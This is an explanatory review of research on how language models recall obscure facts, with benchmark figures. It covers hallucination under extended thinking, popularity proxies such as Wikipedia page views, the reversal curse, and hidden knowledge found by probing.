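
### When the recalled facts are false

The facts the model recalls can be wrong, and it may then base its answer on them. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check every extracted fact with a web search. *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the check covered hundreds of thousands of pieces of thinking.

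On SimpleQA-Verified, the model answered correctly in 41.4% of cases when all the facts in its thinking were true, and in 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could produce these gaps even if the false facts didn't cause the wrong answers, because a model that knows little about a subject is more likely both to invent details about it and to get the final answer wrong.

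Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, whether or not its thinking contains false facts. Suppose also that it attempts each question 100 times, and that its thinking contains only true facts in 90 attempts at the easy question and 10 at the hard one. If we pool the attempts, the model is correct 82% of the time after true facts and 18% of the time after false ones, even though the false facts did no harm.

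The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question. They plotted each question's success rate after true facts against its rate after at least one false fact, and fitted a line. A slope of 1 through the origin would mean no difference. The slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. If the line starts near zero, a model that answers a question correctly half the time after true facts would do so about 42% or 43% of the time after a false one. When all the questions were pooled, the corresponding ratios were 0.64 and 0.45. Much of the original gap therefore seems to reflect the difficulty of the questions, especially on EntityQuestions.

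Even the smaller gap may overstate the harm. Some of the success rates came from as few as ten attempts, and the random error in samples that small tends to flatten a fitted line. A false fact may also mean that the model has already confused two people, in which case correcting that one fact wouldn't fix the answer. Someone who finds an obvious mistake about the subject in a model's thinking still has reason to distrust the answer, whether or not the mistake caused the answer to be wrong.

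Gekhman and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy would improve if the software kept only the better attempts.

| Attempts kept | Correct, SimpleQA-Verified | Correct, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that recalled any facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those whose recalled facts were all true | 31.3% | 59.8% |

More than half of the gain on SimpleQA-Verified came from keeping only attempts that recalled any facts, which doesn't require checking whether the facts are true. Removing attempts that recalled false facts takes many web searches, and anyone who can search could usually look up the answer instead. The result is probably more useful to developers, who could reward models during training for recalling true facts.

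### Asking for related facts, and training models to recall them

A prompt can produce some of this benefit in a model that doesn't think by default. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, compared ordinary chat models with related models trained to think. They asked for the answer alone, for an answer with an explanation, or for a structured search through related people, things and facts before the answer. On PopQA, the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 scored 43.0% with the answer alone, 50.5% with an explanation and 56.9% with the structured search. Its thinking counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, scored 51.3% with the answer alone and also 56.9% with the structured search.

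The structured prompt also helped with medical codes, which have an official hierarchy. To identify code 57.95, a model can recall the chapter on urinary procedures, then the range from 57.0 to 57.99, then the code itself. On multiple-choice questions about such codes, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 54.1% to 71.7%, while DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 77.8% to 79.2%.

For an obscure person, the prompt might be "First list what you recall about the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, including where he worked and who his contemporaries were. Mark anything you are unsure of. Then say where he was born, or say that you don't know." The list also gives the reader several details to check.

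Extra instructions add little when a model already thinks. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) added "think step-by-step" to prompts for four such models. Accuracy on TriviaQA and Natural Questions rose by an average of only 0.8 points. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the four, went from 90.8% to 91.5% on TriviaQA. Preventing models from thinking lowered scores by an average of 6.9 points.

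Ma and Hewitt suspected that developers had trained these models to think mainly about mathematics and code, and that training on factual questions would help. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on questions from TriviaQA. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes repeated attempts and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the better-scoring ones. An exact answer earned one point, a response that contained the answer among other words earned half a point, and a wrong answer earned nothing. Using the wrong format incurred a small penalty. The score did not depend on what the model wrote while thinking.

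| Test | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (new questions) | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The gains shrank as the questions became less like the training questions, and the gain on SimpleQA was small enough to be due to chance. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts, without reinforcement learning, raised its TriviaQA score only to 63.8%.

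It isn't clear what the model learned. Its thinking became slightly longer, from an average of 94 tokens to 107 on TriviaQA, but not noticeably better. Before training, it attributed *Plain Tales from the Hills* to "Abdul Hamid"; afterwards, it named Rudyard Kipling immediately. When asked for the country of the Manuel M. Torres Dam, it answered South Africa before training; afterwards, its thinking went through Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before reaching the correct answer, Mexico. Ma and Hewitt note that the right text for recalling a fact is whatever brings it out, which may not look like good reasoning to a person.

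Zhang and colleagues found stronger evidence that training can improve access to facts a model already has. They trained Qwen3-8B on questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in a large collection of training text. They then tested it on different kinds of facts that appeared often in that collection but that the model had failed to give in three attempts. It answered 10.1% of them after reinforcement learning, but only 1.0% after conventional training on the same questions with the correct answers supplied. Neither version had seen the test facts during the extra training, so the difference probably came from better recall. The test facts were all frequently mentioned, so the result provides little evidence about obscure ones.

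### Whether thinking increases hallucination

Several studies seem to show that thinking before answering makes recall less reliable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which models trained to think hallucinated more than other models, including on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. But the models compared also differed in their training, so the thinking itself may not be the cause. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) links the problem particularly to models that received only part of the usual training after the initial stage.

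*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on things that don't exist, also reports more hallucination in models trained to think. But giving them more room to think did not raise the rate, and GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium thinking setting than at its low one. How these models are trained may therefore matter more than how much they write.

Switching thinking on and off in the same model gives a cleaner comparison. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) does this with six models, all since replaced by newer ones. The table shows their results on SimpleQA, with precision calculated from the other figures. Each cell gives the result without thinking, then with a little thinking.

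| Model | Correct | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 8% → 9% |

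Thinking increased wrong answers in two models, mostly because they attempted more questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave many more false answers with thinking on, but its answers were about as reliable as with thinking off. Precision improved in five of the six models and fell slightly in Claude Sonnet 4, whose prompts also differed between the two modes. The two Qwen models became more cautious without recalling more, probably because they had never learned most of the facts.

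Thinking can make some answers worse even when it raises average accuracy. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B's answers to each TriviaQA question with and without thinking. Thinking corrected a wrong answer on 11.7% of the questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 7.5%. For example, when asked which country administers Christmas Island, the model correctly answered Australia without thinking. With thinking, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

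Some of these reversals must be due to random sampling, since two runs in the same mode would also disagree at times. Still, the model's thinking in these cases often contained phrases such as "Hmm, not sure" and "But wait". Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model on attempts both with and without thinking, and giving thinking a relative advantage only when it improved on the direct answer. Average accuracy across six tests rose from 27.6% to 29.6%.

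Thinking for longer helped much less than thinking at all. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models at several thinking settings and found that accuracy did not consistently improve for most of them. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 points as its thinking grew from about 300 tokens to 3,300, and GPT-OSS-20B's rose by 25 points. For GPT-OSS-20B, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer at the lower setting. In one case, the model began with "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details such as a CV it could check, and ended up "fairly sure" of the wrong year.

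The researchers also give a mathematical reason for the limit. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and write I for the amount of information the trained model contains about the answer. Thinking only processes what is already in the model, so it can't increase I. If there are m equally likely answers, the chance of an error is at least:

1 − (I + log 2) ÷ log m

If a model knows nothing about a person's birthday, I is 0 and m is 365, so the model will be wrong at least 88% of the time however long it thinks. The formula gives only a minimum, and the true figure is above 99%. This is compatible with the gains Gekhman and colleagues found, since thinking can still bring out a fact the model has learned but doesn't produce directly.

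For a closed-book question, thinking is therefore worth turning on, but not at the highest setting. Longer thinking is more useful when the model can search. On difficult research questions, Zhao and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% with a search tool. Without one, nearly 20 times as much thinking left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 points.

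## Estimating how obscure the fact is to the model

The best guide to whether a model has learned a fact is how often the fact appeared in its training text. Users can rarely count this, but they can look up stand-ins such as page views, and researchers have tested several of them.

### Why frequency predicts recall

Training adjusts the weights a little for each sentence, so a fact stated in thousands of documents, in many different wordings, produces thousands of adjustments, compared with two for a fact stated in two documents. Training on everything else also keeps changing the same weights. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) survey research on the "long tail", the huge number of things that texts rarely mention. They describe a rare fact's average effect on the weights as proportional to its share of the training text and easily overwritten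 by more common material.

Training also favours whatever predicts well on average. Badhe and colleagues note that if the training data contains little about a particular person born in eighteenth-century France, the model may predict that the person was a peasant. This may be why wrong answers about obscure people often sound typical.

### Counting documents in the training text

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured the effect of frequency directly. They first ran an entity linker, a program that identifies the person, place or thing each name refers to, on 2.1 terabytes of text from five public collections, including some used to train open models. This took about three weeks on a 128-core machine.

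They then ran the linker on questions and answers from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. If a question named several entities, they used the one that appeared most often alongside the answer.

A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When the researchers read one randomly chosen document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Even so, this rough count of documents was strongly related to accuracy. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when the count was around 10, and more than 55% when it was around 10,000.

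Counting only the documents that mention the question's subject worked less well than counting those that mention both the subject and the answer. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither the number of documents mentioning the subject nor the number mentioning the answer correlated with accuracy. A fact about a famous person can therefore be obscure if few documents connect the person with that fact.

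Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with people who had answered Natural Questions while looking at the relevant Wikipedia text. These people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training text.

To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on one of the collections. They then chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every relevant document for those questions, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, so there was little accuracy to lose. The deletions removed about 30% of the collection, so the second model also had less training, but this made it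 only slightly worse overall. Most of the drop on the chosen questions therefore probably came from losing their relevant documents.

Kandpal and colleagues also found that BLOOM's accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in parameters. Extending this trend, they estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters, nearly six million times BLOOM's size, to match people or a strong system that used search. (Their introduction gives a smaller figure, 10^15, as an example.) The estimate, now outdated, assumed that future models would resemble BLOOM in everything but size. Models with roughly a trillion (10^12) parameters have since become far better at obscure facts.

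Questions ranked similarly by number of relevant documents across the five collections, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Developers keep most current training text private, but given this similarity, a fact that is rare in public web collections is probably rare in the private text too.

### Page views and the PopQA test

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) estimates how obscure a fact is from the monthly page views of its subject's Wikipedia article, a measure that doesn't require the training text or the answer. The paper's test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, covering 16 types of fact and subjects with a wide range of page views.

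The strongest of the ten models Mallen and colleagues tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of the questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects it scored 19%, little better than two much smaller models, which scored 15% and 16%. Larger models did better than smaller ones mainly on subjects with more than 10,000 views a month. Mallen and colleagues concluded that making models bigger would not help much with unpopular subjects. Kandpal's team found that size did help with rare facts, but that accuracy rose too slowly with size for any model practical at the time to solve the problem.

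Popularity predicted accuracy better for some types of fact than others. Questions about occupations, authors and film directors were hard, and the larger models did much better on them when the subject was popular. Questions about countries and sports were easier, and popularity mattered less. The models could often guess a country from a name, or give the most common answer, as BERT did on LAMA.

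Mallen and colleagues then searched only if the subject's page views fell below a threshold, and otherwise relied on the model. Searching every time cost more money and made some answers wrong. With one search program, GPT-3 got 17% of the questions right only when it searched, but it got another 10% right only when it didn't, usually because the search had returned an unhelpful page.

They set a separate threshold for each type of fact by trying different values on three quarters of the questions, then tested the thresholds on the rest. For popular subjects, the best version used a background document written by GPT-3, and for the others it used one found by search. It scored 46.5%, 5.3 points better than any method that treated all questions alike. The rule also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by up to half.

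The best number of page views below which to search depends on the model, the type of fact and the quality of the search tool. Under the rule, GPT-3 used keyword search for about 40% of PopQA's questions, while smaller models needed to search for almost all of them. A stronger model should therefore need to search less, unless the search tool has improved as well.

### Popular subjects with unpopular facts

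Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, ranked subjects by popularity and divided them into three groups. The "head" contains the most popular subjects, which together account for the first third of the total popularity score. The "torso" accounts for the second third and the "tail" for the rest. Because popularity is so uneven, the groups differ greatly in size. Of about 7.5 million titles in the film database IMDb, only 767 are in the head, and 99.94% are in the tail.

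The test has about 18,000 questions, half of them on general subjects and the rest on films, books and academic research. The prompt included an instruction to answer "unsure" if not confident. The table shows GPT-4's results, with precision calculated from the other figures.

| Questions | Correct | Wrong | Unsure or blank | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, head | 47.6% | 30.2% | 22.2% | 61% |
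| General, torso | 36.5% | 24.1% | 39.4% | 60% |
| General, tail | 27.3% | 21.6% | 51.1% | 56% |
| Films, head | 59.3% | 14.8% | 25.9% | 80% |
| Films, torso | 55.0% | 16.9% | 28.1% | 76% |
| Films, tail | 10.9% | 14.7% | 74.4% | 43% |

GPT-4 answered less than half the general questions correctly even when the subjects were popular. Restricting the head to its most popular tenth raised accuracy across all the questions only from 40.3% to 46.0%. This is probably because some questions asked for obscure facts about popular subjects. The general questions came from 393 templates, each for a different kind of fact. One question asked for the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford, and GPT-4 answered Balliol instead of Churchill College, Cambridge. Trinity is well known, but few documents are likely to mention its sister college.

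On general questions, GPT-4 handled obscure subjects mostly by answering less often, so its precision was only about five points lower than on popular subjects. On films, its precision fell by almost half, even though it left three quarters of the questions about obscure subjects unanswered. Someone who sees only the answers a model gives may therefore overestimate how much it can recall about obscure subjects in one field, and how reliable it is in another.

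### Which types of fact are harder

Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, tested 31 models on 134 types of fact. Half the facts were about subjects in the top quarter by page views, and half were about subjects in the bottom quarter. A subject's popularity and the type of fact both predicted accuracy well, and better than the general subject area, such as finance or travel. Models did well on questions about countries and badly on dates and other numbers.

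Naming a person's country correctly is weak evidence that the model will also get their date of birth right, because the country is easier to guess. There are about 200 countries, and a person's name, language or employer often narrows them down. A date of birth has thousands of possible values, usually with no such clues.

A wrong number may still be close. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) compared the river lengths that models gave with those in Wikidata. GPT-5 was off by an average of 17% for rivers in the tail and 4% for rivers in the torso. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was off by 80% and 21%. A length that is 17% off may be good enough to tell a stream from a major river, but a birth year that is slightly off is wrong.

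### Stand-ins that anyone can look up

Four measures are easy to find for a person, place or work.

| Stand-in | Where to find it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | Wikipedia's page-view statistics | News may have raised the figure after the model's training ended |
| Number of web pages | A search for the full name in quotation marks | The total is a rough estimate and includes copies, bare lists and other people with the same name |
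| Language editions | The list of languages on a Wikipedia article | Someone well documented in one language may have only one article, while software may have created short articles in many languages |
| Database links | The subject's Wikidata entry and the items that link to it | Bulk imports create entries for things that few texts discuss |

These measures can disagree considerably. Braslavski and colleagues compared page views, incoming links, edits and article length for rivers, natural disasters and car models. Views of English and Chinese articles correlated at 0.62 for rivers and 0.60 for cars, but only 0.16 for disasters. Someone who checks only English page views could easily misjudge how much Chinese text there is about a Chinese flood.

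A database can make an entity seem more or less obscure to the model than it is. Wikidata has entries for about 426,000 rivers, but fewer than a tenth have an English Wikipedia article, and Braslavski and colleagues suspect that someone imported the rest in bulk. Many of the entities that Hu and colleagues extracted from GPT-5.1 had no Wikidata entry. Most of those appeared fewer than five times in the extracted collection, so the model may have been able to recall little about them, but a missing entry doesn't mean that it could recall nothing.

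Combining measures can reduce the effect of one misleading figure. Maharjan and Liu (2026), in *ShadowBench*, used this score:

Popularity = 0.5 × page views + 0.3 × references + 0.2 × article length

Each quantity in the formula is the subject's rank within its own field, as a fraction from 0 to 1. An actor in the top 10% for page views and at the median for references and length would score at least 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70. Ranking within a field is sensible because a minor actor may get more page views than a leading chemist. Another researcher could reasonably choose different weights.

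Of the four measures in the table, the number of web pages can come closest to Kandpal's document count if the search includes the type of fact as well as the name. Searching for "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti" together with "born" shows roughly how many pages discuss his birth. This search will probably also turn up the answer, so it makes little sense for a single question, but it is more useful for someone with a list of 500 composers, who can check a sample of 20 before deciding whether to rely on recall for the rest.

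### When several people share a name

A count is useful only if it is for the right subject. Obscure subjects are especially likely to share a name with someone or something else. English Wikipedia had articles on eight Colorado Rivers in September 2025, and Braslavski and colleagues found more than 3,000 shared names among the rivers they studied.

Shared names have also distorted the research on popularity. *LongTailQA* (Xion, Hadler and colleagues, 2026) found that 8% to 30% of the questions about obscure subjects in PopQA and two similar tests used a name that wasn't unique. A question such as "What is Michael Shelley's occupation?" is unfair because the expected answer in PopQA is "singer-songwriter", but there is also a mathematician called Michael Shelley. GPT-3 gave the expected answer from memory, but gave the mathematician's occupation after a search returned his Wikipedia article.

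When Xion and colleagues rewrote the questions to make clear which subject they meant, accuracy rose by up to 24.7%. Systems that used search improved much more than models working from memory. Some of the low scores on obscure subjects therefore reflect ambiguous questions rather than poor recall, but the ambiguity seems to have affected comparisons with search more than scores from memory alone. Besides identifying the person in the prompt, a user should check that any page views or search results are for that person.

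### How far the gap has narrowed

The strongest recent models answer many more questions about obscure subjects than GPT-3 or GPT-4 did, but they still do noticeably worse on obscure subjects than on famous ones. Maharjan and Liu tested two models with multiple-choice questions on facts about named subjects in the top and bottom tenths by their popularity score.

| Subjects | GPT-5.4, top tenth | GPT-5.4, bottom tenth | Claude Sonnet 4.6, top tenth | Claude Sonnet 4.6, bottom tenth |
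|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 97.6% | 89.1% | 98.8% | 91.6% |
| Tennis | 93.4% | 85.1% | 93.4% | 84.8% |
| Actors | 96.8% | 77.6% | 99.1% | 78.4% |

The gap is about 7 to 9 points for technology and tennis, and about 20 for actors. The relative difference in error rates is larger than those figures suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on about one in a hundred questions about the best-known actors, and more than one in five about the least-known.

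*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports how well models answered open questions about facts from Wikipedia articles in the top and bottom fifths by page views. Open questions are harder than multiple-choice ones, where the model only has to recognise the answer. The results cover only facts that each model had encoded, meaning it could reproduce them when given the text that originally surrounded them. A fact counted as recalled only if the model could answer four questions about it, two of which asked for the subject instead of the object. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of these facts from the popular articles and 63.3% from the unpopular ones. Thinking raised these figures to about 96% and 83%, narrowing the gap from roughly 21 points to 12.5.

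Braslavski and colleagues tested the accuracy of longer answers by asking GPT-5 to write about each subject and checking every statement against the subject's Wikipedia article. The article supported 74% of statements about famous rivers and 50% about obscure ones. The share fell from 88% to 63% for disasters and from 77% to 63% for cars. But obscure subjects have shorter articles, so a true statement about them is more likely to go unconfirmed. When they added other Wikipedia pages as evidence, the gap for rivers shrank to 13 points. Most of that change came from a lower score for famous rivers, probably because less relevant passages displaced better ones, so neither estimate of the gap is exact.

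Even the strongest models still often give incomplete answers when a question about an obscure fact has several correct ones. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), the three strongest models, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, almost always recalled at least one correct answer, but each gave the complete set only 50% to 52% of the time. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave the complete set about 5% of the time on average. The difference suggests that size still matters a lot for obscure facts, although larger models also tend to have better training.

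Most of this evidence comes from subjects with a Wikipedia article. Maharjan and Liu required the article to have at least 15 sentences, so their bottom tenth leaves out most people a user would call obscure. The gap is probably larger for people with no article.

### Three people, from famous to barely documented

In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun and colleagues mention three people who are useful to compare: the basketball player Michael Jordan; Josef Kittler, a researcher in pattern recognition; and Tj Singh, who worked on the 2012 film *John Carter*. The table gives rough placements rather than exact counts.

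| Measure | Michael Jordan | Josef Kittler | Tj Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views | Very high | Low | Probably none |
| Web pages | Very many | Many, but mostly lists of papers | Few, mostly film credits |
| Language editions | Many | Few | Probably none |
| Database links | Many, in several databases | Mostly in academic databases | Mostly in film databases |

Jordan scores high on every measure, so a model should be able to recall his birthplace. A basic search for his name also finds a well-known machine-learning researcher, but the basketball player dominates the results. Some facts about him are still obscure. The name of his first landlord, for example, may not appear in any document.

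Kittler's obscurity is harder to estimate, because his page views suggest he is obscure, but his publications put his name on a great many web pages. When asked where he received his PhD, GPT-4 answered the University of Surrey, where he has spent much of his career. The correct answer is the University of Cambridge. His name probably appears next to Surrey far more often than next to Cambridge. The relevant number here is therefore how many pages mention his doctorate, not how many mention him.

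Page views and language editions show only that Singh is obscure. GPT-4 labeled him an actor, a reasonable guess for someone with a film credit, but he worked in visual effects. A profession is usually one of the easier facts to guess, yet a model's answer about his still needs checking. A birth date would be even less likely to be right, because his film work gives no clue to it.

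## Finding out whether a fact is missing or only hard to reach

When a model gives a wrong answer about an obscure person or thing, it may never have learned the fact, or may have learned it but failed to recall it. Both failures look the same to the user, but a better prompt can help only with the second.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues designed a test to distinguish facts a model lacks (the empty shelves) from facts it has but can't reach (the lost keys).

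### One fact, ten questions

The test, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. To build it, Calderon and colleagues took the opening text of thousands of articles and had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out names, dates and other details that a reader couldn't easily guess from the words before them. The same model wrote the questions, then used Google Search to find any with more than one correct answer. If any question failed, the researchers dropped the whole fact.

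One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

| Task | What the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The start of the Wikipedia article, cut off after "along with bassist" | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | The same passage, ending with a question about the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
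| Direct question (two wordings) | Only a question about which bassist formed Love and Money with the three others | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question (two wordings) | Only a question about which band Paterson formed with the three others | Love and Money |
| Multiple choice (four versions) | Each direct or reverse question with four options, such as Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue | As above |

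A question is direct if its answer is the name that comes later in the article, and reverse if its answer is the name that comes first.

Each model answered every question eight times without thinking and eight times with it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers. The grade for a question is:

grade = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

The grade excludes partly correct answers and non-answers, so three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four non-answers give a grade of 0.75. A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5.

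A fact counts as encoded if the model, without thinking, passes at least one of the two tasks that include the passage. It counts as known only if the model passes all four direct and reverse questions. For example, a fact is encoded but not known if the model completes the passage with Paterson's name seven times out of eight and passes both direct questions, but names the right band in only three of its eight answers to one reverse question.

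Calderon and colleagues sorted each model's facts into five profiles. The table shows the results for four of the 13 models. The Gemma models are open models from Google, and the number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Profile | Definition | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
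| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

### Most facts were encoded, but many were hard to recall

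Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 had encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, these figures fell to 11% and 12%. In the Gemma family, larger models had encoded far more facts, but recall failures made up a larger share of their remaining errors.

When Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall an obscure fact directly, the fact was usually hard to reach rather than missing. Among facts from the least viewed fifth of articles, about 5% were missing, while about 35% were encoded but not directly recalled. The model had encoded 94.5% of these facts, compared with 99.5% of those from the most viewed fifth. That five-point gap is much smaller than the gap of about 21 points in how often it directly recalled the facts it had encoded. Document-count studies had found that models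 do badly on rare facts, but they couldn't separate these two causes.

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the model couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts it hadn't encoded. This fits the evidence that thinking helps models recall stored facts. Gemma 3 27B, which thought only because it was prompted to, recovered about 21% of such encoded facts, and its answers to the same question became less consistent.

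Some of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, because a model needs to pass only one of two tasks to have encoded a fact, but all four questions to know it. If a model had a 90% chance of passing any question, with or without the passage, and its results were independent, it would pass at least one of the two passage tasks 99% of the time, but all four questions only 66% of the time. This example exaggerates the effect, because a model that passes one wording of a question will probably pass the other. Still, a "recall failure" in this study doesn't necessarily mean that the model would get an ordinary question wrong.

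Results on the direct questions better reflect ordinary use. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but all four questions for only about 65%, so roughly half of its recall failures came from the reverse questions alone.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that a model trained on "A is B" may be unable to produce A when asked about B. They invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", so that the model couldn't have already read about them. They trained GPT-3 on 30 of these facts with the name first and another 30 with the description first, each worded 30 ways.

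| Order in training | Correct in the same order | Correct in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training with the name first, the model was prompted with the description and gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. This makes sense because training on a sentence that begins with Barrington's name makes the film more likely to follow the name, but doesn't make the name more likely to follow the film. When the prompt itself contained "A is B", the model could still easily infer that B is A.

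Real facts show a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Pfeiffer's son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to discuss private individuals, which could explain some of the difference. But Berglund and colleagues found the same pattern in Meta's first Llama models, which had no such training. GPT-4.1's trouble naming the spouses of little-known people may have the same cause.

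Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists in models trained on trillions of tokens because most names and facts are rare even in that much text. To fix it, they trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but the names intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) describes a different change to the training data that also let models reverse facts.

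WikiProfile shows that newer models still have a milder form of the problem. GPT-5 passed the reverse questions for 74% of the facts it had encoded, nine points lower than for the direct questions. With thinking, the gap narrowed to two points. In multiple choice, however, the reverse questions were easier than the direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

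The multiple-choice results don't fully support that conclusion. When "Love and Money" is one of the options, the model can start from the band and check whether Paterson was its bassist, which is the direction in which it learned the fact. It can then pick the right option without any association that leads from Paterson to the band.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, also found signs that models store the two directions separately. They trained Gemma 3 4B to fill in hidden words in passages, sometimes including the name that came first in a fact. The model then answered 45% of reverse questions about invented celebrities correctly, but it answered none when the training never hid that name. Using the model's internal representations, a simple classifier couldn't distinguish pairs made up of a fact and its reverse from pairs of unrelated facts.

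Whichever explanation is right, it is better to ask a question that names the subject articles are likely to be about. "Who was the bassist in Love and Money?" is probably easier to answer than "Which band did Bobby Paterson form?"

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

A model's internal calculations can contain information about the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) called this hidden knowledge and measured it in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, 1,000 times each. If the correct answer wasn't among the results, they added it.

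They then scored every answer in several ways. Some scores used only what the model outputs, such as the probability it gives to the answer, or to the word "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Another came from a probe, a small classifier that the researchers had trained on other questions to judge an answer from the model's internal numbers. They measured knowledge as:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

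One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of about 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. The correct answer scored higher in three pairs by the model's own probabilities, in five by its true-or-false judgements and in all eight by the probe.

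Across the three models, K was 40% higher on average with the probe than with the best score based on output. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not given a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

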